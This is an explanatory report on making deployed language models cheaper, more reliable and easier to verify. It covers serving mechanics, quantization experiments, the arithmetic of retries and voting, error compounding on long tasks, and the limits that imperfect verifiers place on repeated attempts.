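# Making deployed language models cheaper, more reliable and easier to verify: what each method achieves compared with scaling

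## How a deployed language model works and what the levers are

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from its parameters, billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the program predicts text well. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and it goes on for as long as people use the model. Developers can get better results by training a larger model. They can also change how existing models run, by storing the parameters with fewer bits, sending easy requests to a small model, making several attempts at a hard task, or testing the output before anyone relies on it. This report calls these changes levers. How much each one helps depends on how a server processes a request.

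### One request, step by step

The server first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of whole words would be enormous and still lack new ones, while using single characters would make every text very long. The word "unhappiness", for example, can become "un" and "happiness", and a vocabulary usually has 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*). The model turns each token into a long row of numbers, passes these rows through a stack of layers, and calculates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. A selection rule picks one, and the program appends it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

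A language model reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill, because every token of the prompt is already there (*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, 2026). It then writes the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Each new token takes a full run of the model, so a thousand-token answer takes about a thousand passes, while a prompt of the same length takes one.

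Some of the layers are attention layers, in which each token draws information from earlier tokens. To do this, each attention layer computes two rows of numbers per token, a key and a value. These do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache gains one entry with every token, and in the standard design the model rereads all of it at every step of generating text.

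The cache can get very large. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size in bytes, at 16 bits per number, as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

where the first 2 counts keys and values, the last 2 is the bytes per number, and heads are copies of the attention mechanism that work side by side. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 140 gigabytes of parameters, the cache takes 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 at 128,000. GPT-3, an older design in which every head has its own keys and values, would need 618 gigabytes at that length, against 350 for the parameters themselves.

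The server can also keep a cache after it finishes an answer. When the user sends a second message in the conversation, the server can reuse the stored history and process only the new tokens, an operation that *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls append prefill. This saving makes cached input cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 at $3.00 per million input tokens, or $0.30 when the input is already in the cache.

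### Why serving many requests together is cheap

Most models run on GPUs, chips that do a great deal of arithmetic in parallel. A GPU must also fetch data from its memory. It does both at once, so the slower of the two determines how long the work takes. When a model reads a prompt, one fetch of the parameters serves all the prompt's tokens, so arithmetic is usually the limit. When it writes, the same fetch may serve only one token, so the limit is usually memory traffic.

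By a rough estimate, an Nvidia B200 GPU using Gemma-4-31B to write one answer for one user would spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting for data. Gemma-4-31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, needs about 62 billion arithmetic operations per token, two for each parameter. The GPU would do this arithmetic in 0.069 milliseconds at the achievable speed assumed in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*. The parameters fill 62 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and fetching them would take about 11 milliseconds at the memory speed the paper assumes.

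The remedy is batching, or processing many requests together so that one fetch of the parameters serves them all. By the same figures, the arithmetic would take as long as the fetching at about 160 requests. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one Nvidia H100 GPU at an assumed rent of $4 an hour. Handling one request at a time, the GPU produced 139.6 tokens a second, at $7.96 per million output tokens. With serving software that managed the batch continuously, it produced 17,686 tokens a second, at $0.063 per million, but the recorded latency rose from 1.83 to 6.54 seconds. All the requests arrived together, so the GPU was never idle for lack of work; a service with quiet hours would pay more per token.

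Batching does not reduce the work of reading the key-value cache, because every request has to reread its own. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* estimates that, at a context of one million tokens, reading the cache takes 98.5 percent of each writing step for Gemma-4-31B. The estimate is 56 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash, one of several 2026 models that scan a compact index and then read only selected entries. The cache also limits how many requests fit in memory at once. Verma loaded Qwen3-14B on an H100 and found space for 245,088 cached tokens, which works out to 119 requests of 2,048 tokens but only 7 of 32,768. Long contexts are therefore more expensive to serve, because each token requires more cache reading and fewer requests share each read of the parameters.

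### Parameters, precision, experts and reasoning

Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each of a model's parameters. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card. At 16 bits each, they would take up about 5.6 terabytes, but Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit parameters, which take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. Lower precision also means less data to fetch at each step of generating text, but the rounding may make the output worse.

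K3 uses 104 billion parameters, under 4 percent of its total, on each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers consist of many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small component sends each token to a few of them. K3 has 896 experts and selects 16 per token, plus two that every token passes through. This reduces arithmetic but not storage because, as Patel and Singh point out, all the experts must stay in memory in case the next token needs them.

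Many current models also write reasoning tokens, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Each one takes a writing step, like any other token, and adds to the cost. K3 always reasons, and the user can set the effort to low, high or max. The reasoning can be long compared with the answer. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, reasoning used the whole limit on average and left nothing for the answer, and accuracy was 8.4 percent.

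The alternative to all the levers is scaling, which means improving models by training them with more parameters, data and computation. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes Moonshot's previous generation, which had 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters in total and more than three times as many active ones. Moonshot also credits design changes with making K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient, so the step from K2 to K3 was not pure scaling.

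### Three aims and the levers that serve them

The first aim is to make models cheaper. On 512 school mathematics problems, Verma put the computing cost of a thousand correct answers at 12.9 cents with Qwen3-32B and 2.5 cents with Qwen3-8B. The larger model got 94.5 percent right and the smaller one 92.0 percent, so for many purposes the saving is worth the lower accuracy.

Reliability, the second aim, means succeeding consistently across repeated runs and small changes in input, and failing only in predictable and limited ways. This is harder to achieve than one might expect of a computer program. When Verma changed only the routine that computes attention, keeping the model and prompts the same, the generated text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Different text can still give the same answer, but operators can remove this source of variation by keeping the routine fixed.

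Third, people want output that is easier to verify. The benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives coding agents realistic command-line tasks and checks the results with strict tests written for each task. The developers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, report that it scores 65.7 percent. The tests show which attempts passed without anyone having to read the agent's code, but they can catch only the faults that the test writers thought of.

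| Aim | Lever | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | Quantization | Stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits |
| Cheaper | Speculative decoding | A cheap drafter proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass |
| Cheaper | Distillation | Trains a smaller model on the outputs or output probabilities of a stronger one |
| Cheaper | Routing | Chooses one model for each request before any model has answered |
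| Cheaper | Cascade | Calls a cheap model first, and a dearer one only if the first answer looks inadequate |
| More reliable | Longer reasoning, repeated attempts | Spends more tokens on the same task |
| More reliable | Harness changes | Supply better instructions, tools, memory or retries |
| Easier to verify | Exact check | Applies a mechanical rule, such as running tests or checking a formal proof |
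| Easier to verify | Approximate check | A trained model or a person judges the output, and may err in both directions |

The harness in the table is the program around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which builds the prompts, calls outside tools and tracks the state of the work.

Most levers affect more than one of cost, reliability and ease of verification. Having a model attempt the same task several times costs more, and it helps most when a verifier, meaning any procedure that accepts or rejects output, can pick out a good attempt. A dependable verifier can also make it safe to use a cheaper model.

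### Two costs and a waiting time

Providers advertise their prices per token. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). K3's list prices are $3 and $15, three eighths as much.

But users want finished work. Cost per completed task covers everything spent to get one acceptable result, including reasoning tokens, failed attempts and checking. Ignoring cache discounts, K3 would lose its price advantage if it needed three times as many tokens as Fable 5.2 to reach an acceptable result. Verma's figure, in cents per thousand correct answers, is closer to this measure than price per token, but it covers only computing. Someone would still have to find the 8 percent of answers that were wrong, and the cost per completed task depends heavily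 on how they do that.

Response time is a separate matter again. Prompt reading determines the wait for the first token and writing determines the gap between later ones, as *PackInfer* (2026) explains; a model that reasons at length adds thousands of those gaps before the answer begins. Providers can trade speed against cost. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) expresses the trade as

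cost per token = time per token × number of GPUs ÷ batch size

with the cost in GPU-seconds. A larger batch spreads the cost over more requests, but past a certain size it slows every step. More GPUs shorten the step, though not in proportion, because they have to exchange data with one another. The same model can thus sell at several speeds: Franzen reports a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price.

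### Benchmark scores and other evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and the score is usually the share of tasks done correctly. The score depends on the whole test set-up as well as the model. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and changed only the maximum length of the answer. The score rose from 0.08 percent with a limit of 8 tokens, which cut off every answer, to 93.18 percent with a limit of 1,024. Verma also applied three rules for picking out the final number to one fixed set of the model's answers, and the scores ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 percent. Pape and colleagues, whose 2026 survey Verma cites, ran one model under five serving programs and found accuracies up to 16.6 percentage points apart.

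Scores for different companies' models can also come from different test setups. On SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Moonshot ran K3 and two Claude models in one harness and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in another. K3's published results all use maximum reasoning effort, so they are little guide to its performance at the low setting that a cost-conscious customer might choose. A score alone also doesn't show how much money and time the run took, whether the model would succeed at the same task on the next run, or how bad its failures were. A gap of a point or two between models from different companies is weak evidence of a real difference.

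Evidence about the levers has to come from several sources. Calculation shows what must follow if its assumptions hold, such as how small error rates add up over a long task. A controlled experiment changes one thing and shows the effect for the models and tasks tested. Repeated runs show how much results vary when nobody has deliberately changed anything. Price records show how fast buyers' costs fall, but prices reflect profit margins and competition as well as technical gains. Observing systems in use shows what happens with real users and work, but many things change at once, so causes are hard to separate.

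## What calculation shows about retries, long tasks and imperfect checks

### The cost of one success

Suppose that a model completes a task with probability p on each independent attempt, and that someone recognises every failure. Repeating the task until it succeeds then takes 1/p attempts on average. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, accordingly divide the cost of one attempt by the success rate. If the success rate is zero the cost is infinite, since no number of retries would help. Checking costs something too, and a failed attempt needs it as much as a successful one, so the full expression is

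cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) ÷ success rate

Suppose one model costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds 60 percent of the time, while another costs 5 cents and succeeds 95 percent of the time. If checking is free, the first costs 1.7 cents per success and the second costs 5.3 cents. If each check costs 50 cents, the price of 36 seconds of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour, they cost 85 and 58 cents per success. The second model becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about 6 cents. A cheap, error-prone model can therefore save money when a program can check its work, but cost more overall when a person has to read it.

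In image editing, a model with a lower price per image can also cost more per acceptable edit. In *HYPE-EDIT-1*, Chan and Allen (2026) put the cost of human review at 28 cents per image and allowed up to four tries. A model priced at 3 cents per image passed 36 percent of the time and cost $1.42 per acceptable edit. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 13.4 cents per image, passed 64 percent of the time and cost $0.95 per acceptable edit. Chan and Allen work for a company whose model ranked first, but neither of these models is the company's.

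The formula also treats all tasks as equally hard. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) works through a case in which half the tasks have a 90 percent chance of success and half have a 10 percent chance. One attempt at each task completes half of them, an average of two attempts per completion. Nine in ten of the failures are hard tasks, so retrying every failed task once raises completion only to 59 percent, and each additional completion takes about 5.6 retries. If every task had a 50 percent chance, the retries would raise completion to 75 percent, and each additional completion would take two retries.

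An operator deciding whether to allow another attempt should consider the cost of each completion it would add, which can be much higher than the average. From recorded runs of one coding agent, Huang estimates that each completion cost $0.70 with a single attempt and $1.32 on average with up to four, but that those added by the fourth attempt cost about $10 each. If attempts are independent and equally expensive, the cost per added completion never falls from one attempt to the next, so once an attempt isn't worth its cost, later ones won't be either.

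### How errors add up over a long task

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one error ruins the whole, then the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the length that a model completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

A model with 99 percent accuracy per step can complete a 69-step task half the time. With 99.9 percent accuracy it can manage 693 steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long. If the model has to complete the task 99 percent of the time, however, 99.9 percent accuracy per step is enough for only 10 steps.

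Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to defend scaling. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent barely changes scores on a test of short questions, but it multiplies the length of task that the model can complete. By the same arithmetic, any method that lowers accuracy per step by a fraction of a point could make a model much less reliable on long tasks while hardly changing its score on a short benchmark.

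The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea to time instead of steps. He used data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which the research organisation METR tested agents on tasks and recorded how long people needed for each. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Every agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

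Under this model, the task length for 80 percent success is about a third of the half-life (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). For 99 percent success, it is about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, had a 50 percent success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80 percent success rate on 15-minute tasks, which are about a quarter as long. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise. Across models, however, METR found that the 50 percent lengths were four to six times the 80 percent lengths, while a constant failure rate predicts about three times.

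In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, puts the chance of success on a task of length t at

exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

where s sets the overall scale and k the shape. A k of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a lower k means that failures become less frequent as the task goes on. The fitted values were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. This changes the estimates for high reliability enormously. For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, the length for 99 percent success is 52 seconds with a constant rate and 3 seconds with a k of 0.6. A third curve, which fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, gives a 99 percent length 20 times the Weibull's, so Ord considers such estimates deeply uncertain.

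The falling failure rate may reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks rather than agents becoming steadier as they work. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same kind of curve. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of failing each hour on half its tasks and a 5 percent chance on the other half. Overall, 27.5 percent of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 20.5 percent of the remaining attempts fail in the second, because most of those are on the easier tasks. Repeated runs suggest that tasks do differ a lot. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), cited by Zhao, found that 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent predicted if the runs were independent.

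### When steps are not independent

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Without reasoning tokens, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

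One cause was the model's own mistakes. When the researchers put wrong totals into the conversation history, accuracy on later turns fell, and the more errors they added, the further it fell. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not. Reasoning also allowed much longer runs within a single turn. GPT-5, a 2025 model, could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, which would mean roughly one error in 10,000 steps if its errors were independent.

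Zhao found that a task's length can affect even its opening steps. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for much of the effect. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports failure rates that rise during a task, and recommends planning for less than the constant-rate formula predicts. Accuracy measured on short tasks is therefore likely to overestimate p for long ones.

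But the formula can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that errors are never corrected. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1 percent of steps, but notices and fully corrects nine in ten of them. Its effective accuracy per step is then 99.9 percent, and the length of task it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Checking each step can therefore help with long tasks as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many errors. Voting over very small steps, a method covered later, is based on the same idea.

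### At least one success, or all of them

A benchmark that runs each task several times can report two very different numbers. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, usually written pass@k, matters when someone can pick out the good attempt. The chance that all k succeed, written pass^k, matters when an agent handles the same kind of request again and again without supervision. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced the all-k measure for this purpose. With independent attempts at success rate p,

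at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all successes = pᵏ

If a model has a 90 percent chance of success on each of eight independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once is nearly 100 percent, and the chance that it succeeds all eight times is 43 percent.

These figures hold if every task has a 90 percent chance of success. If the agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, both measures are 90 percent. A buyer therefore can't tell from an average success rate alone which agent is consistent. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, ran 25 tasks eight times each in one of its settings. A Gemini model succeeded at least once on 76 percent of the tasks but never on all eight attempts at any of them. An Opus model succeeded at least once on 68 percent of the tasks and on all eight attempts at 24 percent of the tasks. Gemini would be the better choice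 with a dependable verifier, and Opus would be better for unsupervised work.

Treating tasks as equally hard also exaggerates the value of retries. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined the recorded answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to 128 mathematics problems. The model solved 27 percent of them on an average attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would include a correct answer 96 percent of the time. The measured figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

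### The mathematics of voting

Without a verifier, a system can still make several attempts and submit the most common answer. If five independent attempts are each right with probability 0.8, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

so voting raises accuracy from 80 to 94 percent at five times the cost. Voting works in reverse when the model is usually wrong. At 40 percent per attempt, the chance of a correct majority is only 32 percent, although the most common answer may still be right if the wrong ones are all different.

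The gain from voting depends on the errors being independent. Suppose that every attempt fails on one question in ten, and that attempts at the other questions are right 88.9 percent of the time. Average accuracy is still 80 percent, but five votes now give 89 percent, and no number of votes can give more than 90. If all the errors were shared, voting would gain nothing. Attempts by one model come from the same training, so they tend to repeat the same errors. In Iyengar's data, at least one attempt was correct on 98 percent of problems, but the accuracy of majority voting levelled off near 43 percent.

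Adding a different model helps less when both models tend to fail on the same problems. This was the case for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B, whose solution rates had a correlation of 0.80. Iyengar calculated that mixing the two would add 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but it added 1.6.

### Why false acceptances limit retries

The cost formula at the start of this section relied on recognising every failure. Real verifiers make errors of two kinds. Let t be the true-acceptance rate, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

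pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.3, t = 0.95 and f = 0.1, this is 0.285 ÷ 0.355, or 80 percent.

Retrying after a rejection doesn't change this share, because the next attempt has the same odds. It only raises the chance that the system eventually accepts an answer. Iyengar gives the chance of submitting a correct answer within N attempts as the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s, here 0.355, is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt.

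| Attempts allowed | Correct answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| 2 | 46.9% | 11.5% | 41.6% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 17.5% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 79.3% | 19.5% | 1.2% |
| Unlimited | 80.3% | 19.7% | 0% |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that a weak model can't match a strong one, however many attempts it makes, if its accepted answers are right less often than the strong model's single attempts. In the example, the weak model could never match a model that is right 85 percent of the time. The researchers tested this on short programming problems, using the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge whether the accepted programs were correct. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, and several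 weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

Papers on this subject use "false positive rate" in two senses. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 20 percent in the example, while Iyengar uses it for f, which is 10 percent. The value of f depends on the model as well as the verifier. Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs passed the same tests more often, so an operator who changes the model has to measure f again.

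When tasks vary in difficulty, retries with an imperfect verifier make accepted answers less reliable. Stroebl and colleagues give an example based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58 percent of tasks are easy, with an 87 percent success rate, and the rest are hard, with a 13 percent success rate. The verifier accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula, an accepted answer is correct 96 percent of the time on an easy task and 37 percent on a hard one. With one attempt per task, 84 percent of accepted answers are correct. With unlimited retries, every hard task also ends in an accepted answer, so the share falls to 72 percent. Retries raise the share of all tasks answered correctly from 56 to 72 percent, but they also raise the share with a wrong answer submitted from 11 to 28 percent.

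Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a wrong answer as four times as bad as a correct answer was good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

### When the ceiling holds and how to raise it

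The ceiling holds if attempts at a task are independent, if p, t and f stay constant, and if the system submits the first accepted answer or picks one of the accepted answers at random. It disappears if f is zero, as with a sound proof checker applied to a correctly stated theorem. False rejections then only add extra attempts.

With any other verifier, the operator can raise the ceiling by lowering f or increasing p. In the example, reducing f from 10 to 1 percent raises the ceiling from 80 to 98 percent, while doubling p to 0.6 raises it to 93. Requiring approval from two independent verifiers with the original error rates would raise it to 97 percent. The second verifier would add nothing if it made the same mistakes as the first, and Iyengar found that a third of one model's wrong mathematics answers got past at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote among repeated checks can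 lower the ceiling if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

A system can also avoid this particular ceiling by scoring all its attempts and submitting the highest-scoring one. Its accuracy with many attempts then depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are correct. They may be correct more or less often than accepted answers in general.

Wrong answers that get through belong in the cost of a success as well. If each one does damage D, and a check costs c and an attempt a, then

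cost per correct accepted answer = (a + c + (1 − p) × f × D) ÷ (p × t)

With free checks, t = 0.95 and f = 0.1, if each accepted error does a dollar of damage, the 1-cent model costs 8.8 cents per correct answer and the 5-cent model costs 6.1 cents, including that damage. The 1-cent model is cheaper overall only if an accepted error costs less than about 59 cents.

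## Experiments on running models with fewer bits

Quantization's memory savings can be calculated in advance, but its effects on accuracy and speed have to be measured in experiments. These should include long tasks, where small errors add up, as well as short questions.

### How rounding works

A model's parameters, also called weights, usually take up 16 bits each. To shorten them, software takes a small group of weights, finds the lowest and the highest, and sets evenly spaced levels between them. With b bits there are 2ᵇ levels, and the distance between neighbouring levels, called the scale, is

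scale = (highest − lowest) ÷ (2ᵇ − 1)

The software subtracts the lowest value from each weight, divides by the scale and rounds to a whole number, which it stores as the weight's code. To restore the weight, the chip multiplies the code by the scale and adds the lowest value back.

The weights −0.60, 0.07, 0.32 and 0.90 span a range of 1.5. Four bits give 16 levels, so the scale, or gap between levels, is 1.5 ÷ 15 = 0.1. The codes are 0, 7, 9 and 15, and the restored weights are −0.60, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.90. Two bits give only four levels, so the scale is 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5. The restored weights are then −0.60, −0.10, 0.40 and 0.90, and the second has changed sign.

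An extreme value makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the last weight were 6.90 instead of 0.90, the 4-bit scale would be 0.5, and the other three weights would be as inaccurate as they were with two bits. Small groups limit the number of weights affected. *QUASAR* (Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 and 128 weights as common group sizes. But every group needs its own scale, which takes extra storage. With one 16-bit scale for every 64 weights, 4-bit storage takes 4.25 bits per weight.

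Floating-point formats use finer steps for small values than for large ones, unlike integer formats, which use even steps as in the example. The usual 4-bit floating-point code has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, and it can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. NVFP4, Nvidia's version, gives each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale and each table of weights a more precise scale, which comes to about 4.5 bits per number.

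Operators can round the weights, the key-value cache and the activations, which are the intermediate results the layers compute for each token. If only the weights have 4 bits, the chip fetches less data but converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can multiply directly in 4 bits, but only if the activations also have 4 bits.

Developers can round a finished model's weights or train the model to work with rounded weights. The simplest way to round a finished model is to move each weight to the nearest available value. GPTQ picks rounded values that keep each layer's output close to the original on some sample text, and AWQ reduces the rounding error on the weights that most affect the output. Quantization-aware training keeps a precise copy of the weights, computes predictions with rounded ones, and applies the training updates to the precise copy.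 This lets the model adapt to the rounding, but it requires another training run.

### Why saving memory doesn't bring an equal gain in speed

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes a family of six open models, unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The largest has 379 billion parameters, which take up 758 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. About 97 percent of them, or 735 gigabytes, are in its experts. Rounding only the experts to NVFP4 shrinks them to 207 gigabytes. With the other 23 gigabytes unchanged, the total is 230 gigabytes, 30 percent of the original.

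Shrinking the weights doesn't make the model generate text 3.3 times as fast, because the model also has to read its cache, which stays the same size and can be larger than the weights. For each new token, the family's 7-billion-parameter model reads 16 gigabytes of weights and, at its maximum context of about 524,000 tokens, 77 gigabytes of cache. Halving the size of the weights would cut the data read per token at that length by less than a tenth.

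Chips may also be unable to use their 4-bit arithmetic fully when they process few requests at once. The peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B200 is about four times as high at 4 bits as at 16, but its 4-bit units process tokens in blocks of 128. In *ReSET*, response-time targets limited Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) to eight requests at once, so at least 94 percent of each block was padding. They measured the units running at less than 1 percent of capacity. After they wrote a routine for small batches, Qwen3-32B ran up to 1.97 times as fast as at 16 bits.

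The gain can be greater with larger batches. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReQAT*, rounded weights, activations and cache to 4 bits and measured up to 3.1 times as many tokens per second on a B200. Some of that gain came from fitting more requests into memory. When the 16-bit version could also fit the full batch in memory, the gain was 1.8 to 1.9 times. An operator can also use the freed memory for longer contexts or more attempts at the same task.

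In *Jet-QSparse* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a 4-bit cache alone used 29 percent of the usual bytes per token, which should have made room for 3.46 times as many tokens. On two Qwen models, it held 2.58 to 2.76 times as many because the server had to reserve memory for other purposes.

### How much accuracy rounding costs

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, rounded the weights of three open reasoning models after training: Qwen3-4B, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, and Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion parameters per token. They tested plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ and HQQ on all three models, and ParoQuant on only the smallest. They used 100 questions from each of six reasoning benchmarks and three general ones, except for AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems. The table gives the average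 changes on the reasoning benchmarks for the two Qwen models.

| Model and method | Accuracy at 4 bits (points) | Reasoning tokens at 4 bits | Accuracy at 3 bits (points) | Reasoning tokens at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, plain rounding | −11.3 | +43% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, GPTQ | −0.9 | +12% | −5.4 | +49% |
| Qwen3-4B, AWQ | +0.7 | +8% | −26.8 | +276% |
| Qwen3-4B, HQQ | −1.8 | +6% | −17.0 | +292% |
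| Qwen3-4B, ParoQuant | +0.4 | +5% | −6.1 | +25% |
| Qwen3-30B, plain rounding | +0.8 | +43% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B, GPTQ | −0.2 | +4% | −0.1 | +19% |
| Qwen3-30B, AWQ | −0.7 | +14% | −6.4 | +33% |
| Qwen3-30B, HQQ | +2.5 | +4% | −10.4 | +60% |

At 4 bits, only plain rounding of the small model clearly lowered accuracy. Differences of a point or two mean little here, because a 100-question benchmark has a standard error of 3 points at 90 percent accuracy, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Rounding is unlikely to have improved Qwen3-30B. Phi-4's results are hard to interpret because a format mismatch gave it zero on one programming benchmark even at full precision.

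At 3 bits the losses were often large, and most of them would not have shown up on general benchmarks, which test things like common sense and broad knowledge. AWQ lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 26.8 points on the reasoning benchmarks but by only 3.3 on the general ones.

The K2-Horizon family shows a similar effect of size. In a 4-bit format for personal computers, average accuracy fell by 5.3 points for the model with 0.9 billion parameters, 6.9 for 3.7 billion and 2.1 for 7 billion, but did not fall for the two models with more than 30 billion. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Lian and colleagues, who used other benchmarks and always took the model's most likely token, while the K2 Team sampled tokens. But both sets of results suggest that small models, which people often choose because memory is limited, can be compressed the least without losing accuracy.

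Rounding the activations can lower benchmark scores more than rounding the weights. The K2 Team tested its largest model with 4-bit weights and with activations at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Compared with the original, the average over three benchmarks changed by +0.75, −0.07 and −0.74 points respectively. These were single runs, so the differences could be due to chance. In the ReSET experiments, Lee and colleagues averaged eight runs for each of five models with weights and activations in NVFP4. Plain rounding lowered the average on 120 AIME problems from 65.1 to 59.9 percent, with a drop of 7.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Qwen3-32B.

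Results for agents are less certain. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) compared 4-bit with 16-bit weights in small Qwen3.5 models, using 15 data-processing tasks run five times each. The 4-bit version's pass rate was 1.3 percentage points higher at 2 billion parameters, 8 points higher at 4 billion, and 1.3 points lower at 9 billion. The 95 percent intervals for all three differences included zero. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the interval ran from a loss of 10.7 points to a gain of 8, so the study can't rule out a substantial loss.

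### Rounded models often reason for longer

In the study by Lian and colleagues, the rounded models usually wrote more reasoning tokens, even when their answers stayed correct. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning puzzles, Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds at full precision and 292 seconds at 4 bits, although the 4-bit software generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast in a separate test. With GPTQ, the model wrote 28 percent more reasoning tokens on BBH, which would cancel out a 1.28-fold increase in speed.

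BBH was a bad case for 4-bit models. A model that generates tokens 1.3 times as fast but writes 8 percent more of them finishes only about 1.2 times as fast, so buyers who look only at accuracy and tokens per second will overestimate the saving.

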